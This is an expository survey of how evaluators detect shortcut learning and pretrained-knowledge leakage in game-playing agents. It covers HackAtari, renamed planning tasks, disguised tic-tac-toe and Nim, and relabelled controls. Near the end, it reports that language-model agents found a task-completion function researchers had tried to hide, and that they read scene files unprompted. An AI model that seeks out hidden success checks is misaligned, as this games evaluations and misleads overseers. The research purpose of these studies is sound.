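To detect a shortcut that works in every level, a researcher has to change the cue it relies on, because adding more levels won't expose it. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, so a policy that runs right earns the same reward as one that looks for the coin. When di Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

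Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested trained policies on modified Atari games. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most make the game easier or change something that shouldn't matter, such as a colour. If a policy fails when the task becomes easier, added difficulty can't explain the failure.

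The original source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes the game's memory while the game is running. In Pong, the opponent normally follows the ball up and down, which makes its paddle a good guide to the ball's height. The "lazy enemy" version checks the ball's horizontal speed in memory and, whenever the ball is moving towards the agent, holds the opponent's paddle still by repeatedly resetting it to its previous position. The ball moves as before, and the agent still has to return it.

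Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels: DQN, C51, PPO, IMPALA, i-DQN and MDQN. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the original game and had no training on the variations. The main comparison covered 17 games and 32 variations, with 30 episodes for each agent and version. Every algorithm did worse overall on the variations, although IMPALA still scored above expert human players on average.

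The researchers also recruited people to play 15 of the games. Their paper gives the number of participants as 128, 134 and 160 in different places. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. The table gives the interquartile mean score in the original game and then in the variation. An interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. For people, the researchers calculated this mean for each player and then averaged the players' means.

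| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar: player becomes a paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 115 → 360 |
| Asterix: player becomes Obelix | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 1,358 → 20,384 |
| Bank Heist: two police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |
| Bowling: pins at the top | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 | 110 → 192 |
| Boxing: player is red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
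| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes aligned and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Pong: lazy enemy | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
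| River Raid: restricted shooting | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 | 2,407 → 13,223 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Star Gunner: no mountains | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. Their small drop in Bank Heist came from a change that adds pursuing police but also raises the reward for robbing a bank, and the new Ms. Pac-Man maze isn't obviously easier. In the agents' worst results, PPO and IMPALA scored zero in Kangaroo with every danger removed, and PPO scored 8 in Freeway with all the traffic stopped.

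Raw scores can be misleading when a variation changes how many points are available. In Bowling, both agents' scores rose, but so did the score of a player pressing buttons at random, from 63 to 90. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random score from both results before measuring the change. On that measure, IMPALA lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more.

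### What a failed simplification reveals

Pong gives the clearest evidence of a learned shortcut. The modified game leaves the ball unchanged but removes the link between the ball and the opponent's paddle. PPO went from winning easily to losing badly, as would be expected of a policy that tracks the paddle. Delfosse and colleagues had earlier found that agents also did worse when the opponent was hidden. Maps of the parts of the screen that influence the network had not exposed the problem, because they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

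Other failures have more than one possible explanation. An agent that trained only with its usual colour has never seen a red boxer. When its policy fails to transfer, the agent may have relied on colour as a shortcut, or its network may produce poor outputs for unfamiliar images. Only a more specific test could identify the cause.

In Kangaroo, the intended goal is to bring the mother kangaroo to her joey, but the game also gives points for punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents tend to fight the monkeys rather than reach the joey. An agent that learned to do this followed the reward correctly in the original game, but the behaviour becomes useless when the monkeys are removed. The reward is partly at fault, and a better learner might do the same.

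The comparison with people also has limits. Participants could learn during their 15 minutes with the variation, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. Participants were also beginners, so their scores had much more room to rise and less room to fall. In the original Pong, they scored −15, only about five points above a random player. Their results varied a lot, and the 95% confidence intervals for the original and changed games are clearly separate in only six of the fifteen games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. The general pattern is still hard to dismiss, because easier games rarely made people play worse but often made the agents play much worse.

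After the changes, PPO still scored over five times as much as people in Star Gunner, and IMPALA won at Pong while people lost, so the table does not show that people played better in absolute terms. It compares how well agents that each learned one game from scratch adapt, which is a narrower subject than the paper's title suggests.

Training noise didn't prevent any of this. The experiments used sticky actions with a probability of 0.25 and random delays at the start of each episode, much the same measures that failed to expose memorisation in Zhang and colleagues' mazes. The opponent's paddle still moves with the ball under such noise, so nothing in training discourages an agent from relying on that link.

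Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the full image. One version received only simple masks marking where the objects are. Its score in Boxing stayed at 96 when the player turned red, and its score in Breakout went from 259 to 256. In lazy-enemy Pong it still won, but with 12 points instead of 19. It scored nothing in Freeway with stopped cars, so the masks helped mainly with changes in appearance.

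Object masks are a form of feature engineering, and MineRL banned hand-written image processing to keep designers' knowledge out of the agents. Here, similar knowledge made trained policies more robust. A benchmark that excludes such knowledge may measure learning more fairly but produce agents that transfer less well.

HackAtari's agents did not train on varied versions of their games, so their failures don't show whether the algorithms could learn the variations or what domain randomisation could have achieved. PPO might master Freeway with stopped cars within minutes if retrained, which would count as a success in a contest like MineRL.

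### Training on scrambled labels

Stronger obfuscation, with a new embedding in every episode, might produce policies that transfer. MineRL used one embedding throughout a training run, so an agent could learn it once and rely on it. If the embedding changed in every episode, no fixed response would work, and the agent would have to discover what its observations and actions meant while playing.

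Suppose one of $n$ discrete actions crafts a pickaxe, the labels are in random order, and the agent tries the actions one at a time, without repeats, until it succeeds. It needs $(n+1)/2$ attempts on average, which is 10.5 for 20 actions and 75.5 for the 150 clusters that the MineRL team NoActionWasted used. Either fits within an episode of 18,000 steps, provided that the agent is already beside a crafting table with the right materials and remembers what it has tried.

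Tang and Ha approached part of this problem through the design of the network in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021). Each number in the observation, or each patch of an image, goes to its own copy of the same small network, which also receives the agent's previous action. In simplified form, copy $i$ produces a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and the policy receives a weighted average of the values, with a learned query $q$:

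$$m = \sum_i \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j}}\, v_i.$$

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so shuffling the inputs leaves $m$ unchanged. Tang and Ha's agents kept working even when the researchers reshuffled the observations during an episode. This robustness comes from the architecture, without training on shuffled inputs. Robustness to reordering wouldn't be enough for MineRL's embedding, which mixes the item counts together, and it doesn't help with relabelled actions.

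*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii et al., 2023) describes Headless-AD, a model that represents actions by random vectors and has no output layer tied to a fixed list of actions. It therefore has to infer from recent experience what each vector does. After a single training run, it could use sets of actions that differed in size, order and meaning from those it had trained on. The tests were simple choice problems and a small grid world, all much shorter and simpler than the diamond task.

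*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), by Kirsch and colleagues, comes closest to testing obfuscation as a training method. The researchers expanded a limited collection of reinforcement-learning tasks into a much larger one by applying random projections to recorded experience, which mixed the original numbers into new combinations. They then trained a transformer, a network that can use a long history of earlier steps, on the results. The trained network could use its recent experience to improve at robot-control tasks outside its training set, such as balancing a pole, without changing its weights.

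The distinction between algorithm transfer and policy transfer is less clear for agents that learn through memory. Their weights stay fixed, as in a zero-shot test, but they use memory to learn from the new environment, much as a retrained algorithm would. For a fair evaluation, evaluators have to state how much experience the agent receives before scoring begins. An agent that needs five episodes to work out its controls would fail if scored on the first episode but might pass if scored on the sixth.

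Work by Kirsch and colleagues suggests that random projections can encourage this kind of learning, but it doesn't show that MineRL's obfuscation did so. Their agent was trained on many different projections and could use its memory to work out each new one. In MineRL, each learner was given only one encoding, so even an agent with memory had no need to learn to decode others.

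## When the agent brings its knowledge from pretraining

Most of the agents described so far began with random weights and learned their game from rewards or recordings, but a language model has been trained on text about many games before it plays one. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) gives the example of Voyager, a Minecraft agent that uses GPT-4 to set goals and write code to achieve them. GPT-4 had learned the basics of Minecraft in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, so Voyager did not have to learn through play that zombies drop rotten flesh.

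MineRL's safeguards don't work well against this kind of knowledge. A reviewer can find the line where an entrant hard-codes the recipe for a pickaxe, but a language model stores the recipe across billions of weights, and the entrant's code may contain little more than a request for the next action. Organisers can't retrain such a model from scratch for each test, because pretraining costs far too much. MineRL's ban on networks trained on Minecraft data would exclude practically every general-purpose language model. An evaluator has to change the words or the rules of the game and measure how the score changes to find out how much an agent relies on knowledge from pretraining.

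Knowledge from pretraining is often welcome, as when an office assistant already knows what an invoice is. But if a benchmark is supposed to measure how well an agent learns an unfamiliar environment, a familiar name can reveal what the agent was supposed to work out.

### Changing the words or the rules

Evaluators have used three kinds of change, which affect a knowledgeable agent differently.

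| Change | Example in Minecraft | Effect on an agent that knows the game |
|---|---|---|
| Empty labels | "Craft pickaxe" becomes "k" | The name no longer identifies the command |
| Misleading labels | "Craft pickaxe" makes a torch, and "craft torch" makes a pickaxe | The name suggests the wrong command |
| Changed rules | A pickaxe requires a bone instead of sticks | The remembered recipe fails |

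A player can't always tell misleading labels from changed rules. If "poison" restores health and "water" reduces it, the designer may have swapped either the names or the effects. The difference matters when new rules alter the structure of the game. If pickaxes required bones, the agent would have to look for skeletons, which might make the task much harder. Swapping or scrambling names leaves the best possible score unchanged, as it did for MineRL's relabelled actions, so any drop in score must come from the agent.

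### Planning with random names

In automated planning, a program called a planner works out a sequence of actions from a formal task description. Planning is convenient for testing the effect of meaningless names, because another program can check every plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) took eight types of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks of each type, then replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. The language models had no tools, and each prompt included two worked examples from other types of task.

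The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved, including models that the researchers added in a later update.

| System | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

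GPT-4.1's collapse fits the view that language models plan by matching familiar words, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results don't. Gemini lost only 6% of its solved tasks and nearly matched Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks and isn't affected by names.

Random names did not always hide the task from Gemini 3.1 Pro, however. Its written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight types from their structure. For example, it could identify Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, even with every word replaced. Corrêa and colleagues note that earlier exposure to similar tasks may have helped it there. But with random names, the model solved 7 fewer tasks in the four types it recognised (97 instead of 104) and 7 fewer in the four it didn't (134 instead of 141). If recognition had been the main reason for its success, its score should have fallen much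 more on the types it didn't recognise.

GPT-5 shows a different pattern. It lost 41% of its solved tasks in the four types that Gemini recognised, and 17% in the others. Those four may simply be the best-known types, where familiar names would help the most. The counts per type are small, though, and some rose with random names. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 35 block-stacking tasks with the original names and 39 with random ones.

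### Choosing meaningless labels

Researchers can't assume that all meaningless labels are equally easy to use. Świechowski and colleagues tested this with 35 games from General Game Playing, the field whose early competitions replaced the words in the rules with nonsense. The models received a game's rules and five successive moves, and had to write out the resulting position. The table shows the percentage of positions they got completely right.

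| Model | Original names | Random strings | Numbered placeholders | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Unrelated dictionary words, such as "chair" for a chess piece, were the hardest for all four models. Świechowski and colleagues think the words' ordinary meanings interfered with the rules, which would make these words closer to misleading labels than to empty ones. Placeholders such as "term1" and "term2" have no ordinary meanings, but they look alike and are easy to mix up.

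The researchers describe the overall loss as mild, which is reasonable for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, but GPT-OSS lost about 80% of its correct answers. The effect also depends on the measure. A more lenient score gives partial credit. It is the number of facts that the model's answer and the correct position share, divided by the number of distinct facts in the two combined. By that score, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with random strings (0.898) than with the original names (0.865).

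Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues got nearly the opposite result in a game of their own. The agent is in a vault with several locked doors. Searching a door produces the key to a random door and one of several kinds of shard. The agent can keep searching until it has all the keys, or combine the right two shards into a machine that supplies the key to any door. Every episode uses new labels for the doors, keys, shards and machine. They tested Claude Opus with three kinds of label, running 40 episodes with each kind.

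| Labels | Example | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand | 24 of 40 |
| Random letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 |
| Single letters | k | 26 of 40 |

The nonsense words led the model to invent a fantasy story. In one episode, it made up a hint about fusing three shards into a "masterglyph", added magical objects that weren't in the game, and wrote its own victory messages. With random strings, it lost track of what it was holding and tried to use objects that didn't exist. Single letters caused neither problem, so the main experiments all used them.

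A difference of two episodes in 40 is far too small to show that single letters work better than nonsense words. The evidence for letters comes mostly from what the model wrote during the episodes. Single letters also provide only 26 labels. The complete failure with random strings is harder to explain, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 planning tasks with them. In the vault game, the agent has to remember labels and copy them back one action at a time over a long exchange, whereas a planner can write its whole answer at once. The game and the planning tasks were also tested with different models. These results don't identify one best kind of label, so an evaluator should try several with the agent and game being tested.

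### Lost knowledge or harder reading

If an agent scores lower with random names, it may be unable to use what it learned in pretraining, or the text may just be harder to process. Language models process text in tokens, which are common words or pieces of words. A random string takes several tokens, where a familiar word often takes only one, and a single wrong character can make an answer wrong.

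The planning results show signs of this extra work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. A model that reaches its limit can fail a task it could have solved with more tokens.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate was 9 percentage points lower with numbered placeholders than with the original names after one move, and 18 points lower after ten. Świechowski and colleagues suggest that models track long games less well without familiar words. But occasional copying mistakes would also widen the gap, because one wrong fact can corrupt every later position.

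Results on computer code suggest that strong models can often manage without meaningful names. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always did. The researchers then removed the comments and scrambled all the names in the programs. When the models reasoned step by step, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 85.1% to 83.8% and DeepSeek-V3's from 86.3% to 81.7%. The much smaller GPT-4.1 Nano fell from 82.2% to 68.9%.

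A glossary could separate the two explanations. The evaluator would keep the random names in the task but add a list that translates them into the original ones. The agent would then have the meanings again but would still have to read and write the awkward strings. If $S$ is the score in each condition,

$$S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{random}} = \underbrace{\big(S_{\text{original}} - S_{\text{glossary}}\big)}_{\text{harder reading}} + \underbrace{\big(S_{\text{glossary}} - S_{\text{random}}\big)}_{\text{lost meaning}}.$$

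For example, if an agent scores 80 with the original names, 70 with random names and a glossary, and 50 with random names alone, then 10 of the 30 lost points come from the difficulty of reading random names and 20 from not knowing what they mean. This split is approximate, because looking up names in the glossary also takes effort.

An agent may also do badly because it doesn't try the unlabelled options. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave models a long-division problem and up to 20 tools with single-letter names. One tool returned the answer and the others returned "no result". Qwen3.5 27B found the useful tool only 2% of the time. In most episodes it called no tool at all and did the division by hand, usually correctly. When the researchers added to the prompt that one of the tools could solve the problem, it found the tool 60% of the time. The labels still gave no clue to which tool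 was useful, so the low figure was mostly due to the model not trying the tools.

### Labels that point the wrong way

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEnv*, used language models to generate 36 small text environments. In eight of them, the meanings are inverted, so poison might restore health and water might reduce it. Averaged over seven models, agents earned 40.7% of the estimated maximum reward in the inverted environments and 34.9% in the ordinary ones. Six of the seven models did better in the inverted ones, although an agent that relies on the ordinary meanings of words should do worse there.

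The comparison is flawed because the inverted environments were different games and may have been easier. The researchers therefore took ordinary environments and inverted what the agent saw without changing the rules. They tried this in three environments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its scores fell by 68.8%.

| Task | What the researchers inverted | Average score | Did the model notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
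| Find a critical point in an electromagnetic field | The scale from 0 to 3 | 26.7% | Often suspected it |
| Reach a treasure in a grid | The symbols for paths and walls | 0% | Yes, after walking through a "wall" |
| Fill in missing pixels in a picture | The colour numbers, from 0 to 15 | 8.6% | No |

In the grid, the model worked out that the symbols were reversed but still never reached the treasure within 40 steps. In the picture task, it kept writing colour 15 where the answer was 0, even though the environment reported an error each time. For this model, noticing an inversion was evidently not enough to act on it successfully. Three environments and one fairly small model from 2025 can't show how common the problem is.

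It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from pretrained knowledge. In the field and grid tasks, the written key still gave the old meanings of the numbers and symbols, which were now false. An agent with no knowledge of electromagnetic fields would also have made mistakes if it trusted the key. A cleaner test would invert only the ordinary meanings of words, without giving the agent any false information about them.

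A General Game Playing example isolates the influence of background knowledge better. The rules of a trading game called "farmers" lack two common-sense provisions, that players lose the different goods they held before when they buy something and when they grow something. The game is playable without these provisions, but the models acted as if the rules included them and gave wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro could read the rules, since it pointed out the omissions when Świechowski and colleagues asked it to look for mistakes, but when predicting the game it followed the rules that such a game would normally have.

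Agents can learn inverted rules from experience. One AutoEnv game is a farm with counter-intuitive rules and frequent rewards. A language model studied the agent's earlier attempts and rewrote the agent's instructions ten times, without changing the agent's code. The agent's score rose from about 25% to 47% of the estimated maximum. The final instructions were to observe before acting and to follow a fixed order of priorities, such as harvesting ripe crops before feeding animals.

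### Disguised tic-tac-toe and Nim

A disguise can also replace the whole description of a game while preserving every possible sequence of moves. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, did this with tic-tac-toe. In one version, two players take turns to claim numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe played on a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

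$$\begin{matrix} 2 & 7 & 6 \\ 9 & 5 & 1 \\ 4 & 3 & 8 \end{matrix}$$

A harder version adds 5 to every number, so players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. Another turns the number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in exactly three jumps.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows the percentage of its moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every move was equally good. It also shows how often the summaries of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

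| Model | Ordinary game: optimal | Numbers 6–14: optimal | Named the game | River story: optimal | Named the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 78.5 | 42.4 | 84.4 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 25.6 | 70.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 77.9 | 53.9 | 83.5 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 97.1 | 58.1 | 95.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 99.5 | 41.4 | 100 | 75.6 |
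| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 98.6 | 63.3 | 72.1 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 99.5 | 43.5 | 99.1 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 82.7 | 100 | 97.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 93.7 | 27.7 | 95.9 | 76.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite could play well without naming the game. With the numbers from 6 to 14, it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries, but 99% of its moves were optimal. Naming is an imperfect measure of recognition, because a model may recognise a game without mentioning it. A model that recognises the game may also go back to memorised strategies, which a disguise is supposed to prevent.

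Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises have little effect on performance. This is true of the strongest models, but results on the river story suggest that recognition can matter for others. The two models that named the game least often, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, also had by far the largest drops in performance. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite went from about 4 mistakes per 100 moves to 30. The story may have made the game both harder to recognise and harder to play, so failing to recognise it may not have caused the drops.

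The disguises also made the models write more tokens per move. GPT-5.4 went from 807 in ordinary tic-tac-toe to 3,588 in the river story, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 876 to 2,172. A benchmark that reports only move quality would not show this increase.

Some disguises are themselves well-known puzzles. Seven of the nine models played the plain magic-square version at least slightly better than ordinary tic-tac-toe. Of the other two, GPT-OSS played both equally well and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in either. Rada and Lisý think the magic-square puzzle was probably in the models' training data. Adding 5 to every number made it less recognisable.

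They also disguised Nim, in which players take turns to remove stones from one of several piles. In the version they used, whoever takes the last stone loses. Good players write the pile sizes in binary and compare them digit by digit with exclusive or, an operation that gives 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. The experiments began with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which give

$$001 \oplus 011 \oplus 101 \oplus 111 = 000.$$

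A result of zero means the player about to move will lose against perfect play, except near the end, when only single stones remain and a different rule applies.

The disguised versions of Nim turned the piles into light bulbs that players dim, had players add stones instead of removing them, or told a story about four people escaping across a grid. Most models still played almost perfectly. Performance fell most when players added stones, but GPT-OSS still chose an optimal move 91.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes in that version, though it named Nim in only 76% of its reasoning summaries. Disguising Nim may have lowered performance less than disguising tic-tac-toe because Nim has a short formula, while tic-tac-toe players have to notice threats all over the board.

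An evaluator can also test for memorised play by steering the game into unusual positions, without disguising the game. GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 ordinary tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent but only 68 against a weaker one. Illegal or unreadable moves ended 23 of its games against the weaker opponent, compared with 8 against the perfect one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that rarely appear in training data. No other model showed such a clear drop in performance against the weaker opponent.

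### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, avoids most of the problems with labels by using original games without instructions, so the agent has no written key to trust and no familiar title to recognise. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few numbered actions, and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by playing.

Pretraining can still help. A model that has read about thousands of video games has some idea that mazes have exits and that a bar shrinking with every move may be a time limit. This general knowledge resembles a person's experience with games, and a benchmark of this kind can hardly exclude it.

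Human designers can also bring their knowledge back in through scaffolding, the code around a model that manages its memory, describes the screen or suggests what to try. Someone who has played the public games can write scaffolding that looks for objects typical of those games. This would be an ordinary shortcut by the designer, which a reviewer could find in the code. Private test games, like the hidden games in the Procgen competition, offer some protection, but only as far as they differ from the public ones. A score for a model with hand-built scaffolding therefore measures the model and the designer together, much as scores did in MineRL's unrestricted track.

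### Training on relabelled controls

The tests so far show how existing models cope with unfamiliar labels. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cope with them better. Their game, FrozenLake-Obscure, is based on a simple exercise in which an agent crosses a grid without falling into holes. The agent normally chooses up, down, left or right, but here it chooses A, B, C or D, and each environment assigns these letters to the directions at random.

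There are $4! = 24$ possible assignments of letters to directions. In open ground, an agent that can see itself move needs to try at most three letters to learn the assignment, because the fourth must be the remaining direction. Near holes, it may die before it learns this. If three of the four neighbouring squares are holes, the first move is fatal 75% of the time, however well the agent reasons.

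The agent therefore plays several different maps with the same assignment. After each map, it writes itself a note, which the program adds to the agent's instructions for the next map. For example, it might write that A means left and C means up. The training method gives the agent credit for its rewards on later maps as well as the current one, so it has a reason to explore the controls and write accurate notes.

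The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on sequences of four maps.

| Success rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| First map | 18% | 45% |
| Fourth map | 28% | 76% |
| Improvement from first to fourth | 10 points | 31 points |

Only part of the rise from 28% to 76% came from the agent learning the controls better, because it also improved on the first map, where it had no notes. The gap between the first and fourth maps is a better measure of that learning, and it roughly tripled. The results were similar on larger maps and in sequences of eight.

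Unlike MineRL's learners, the agent could not store one fixed translation in its weights, because the letters changed between environments. Chen and colleagues trained the agent to work out new labels, and it could then do so for new assignments without further training. The rules of the game stayed the same, so this is not evidence that the agent could handle new rules.

The evidence for transfer to other kinds of task is weaker. The agent improved at Alchemy-Random, where each environment has its own random recipes for combining elements, although it had trained only on the grid. It also improved at simulated computer tasks such as moving files, but there it did no better on later tasks than on earlier ones, so it can't have benefited much from its notes. The researchers say the tasks in each sequence had little in common, and that the cause of the improvement needs further study.

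They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three science and engineering simulations with hidden properties. One was a grid where each square had an unknown cost. Before training, the model did worse on later routes than on the first, even though it had no notes or partial map to use on the first. After training, it did better on later tasks in all three simulations and came close to Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model, though they had set that model to low reasoning effort.

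### Leaks through files

Relabelling fails if the agent can find the original names elsewhere, and it must leave enough meaning for the agent to act. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions for other agents without telling it the task. The paper's method hides the original reward and the environment's rules, and randomises the layouts so that the model relies less on memorised tasks. But the model needs to know which observations and actions its code can use, so the paper describes the remaining information as "minimal, not zero".

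Accidental leaks are harder to control. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that write and improve robot-control programs on 330 simulated tasks. An agent can keep a library of useful code and notes between tasks. In some experiments, the researchers withheld the instruction during practice, so the agent had to explore the scene without knowing its later task.

They found that the task's meaning could get through in several places:

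- LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, includes the instruction in the task file's name, in a block of text inside the file, and in the formal condition for success. Hiding the instruction means removing all three.
- A library that an agent had built on earlier tasks contained a hidden instruction word for word: "Turn on the stove". Another library matched 10 of 40 instructions in LIBERO and 27 of 160 in a varied version of it. The researchers could not use these libraries for the experiments without instructions.
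- Files that describe the simulated objects reveal their exact shapes. Claude Opus 5 read such files in 115 of 179 LIBERO runs, and read the scene files in 1,533 of 1,743 runs of RoboLab, a harder set of tasks. The rules allowed this, but a real robot has no such files to read.

Renaming an object on the screen would have hidden very little from these agents. They could open files, write programs and search for information during a run, and they did so without being asked. In MineRL, an entrant would have had to look for such a leak in advance and build what they found into a submission, where a reviewer might notice it.

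Wang and colleagues also tried to hide the function that reports whether a task is complete. They blocked it in the outer layer of the software, but it was still available one layer down, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol both found it within one session. The researchers dropped that experiment and concluded that "a seal has to be tested by trying to break it".

An evaluator could check whether a relabelled game is still recognisable by giving a capable agent the same files and tools as the agents under test and asking it to recover the original names. If it finds them in a file name or a saved note, the evaluator can remove them before the scored runs. If it recognises the game from its structure alone, better concealment won't help, and the evaluator needs a game with different rules.
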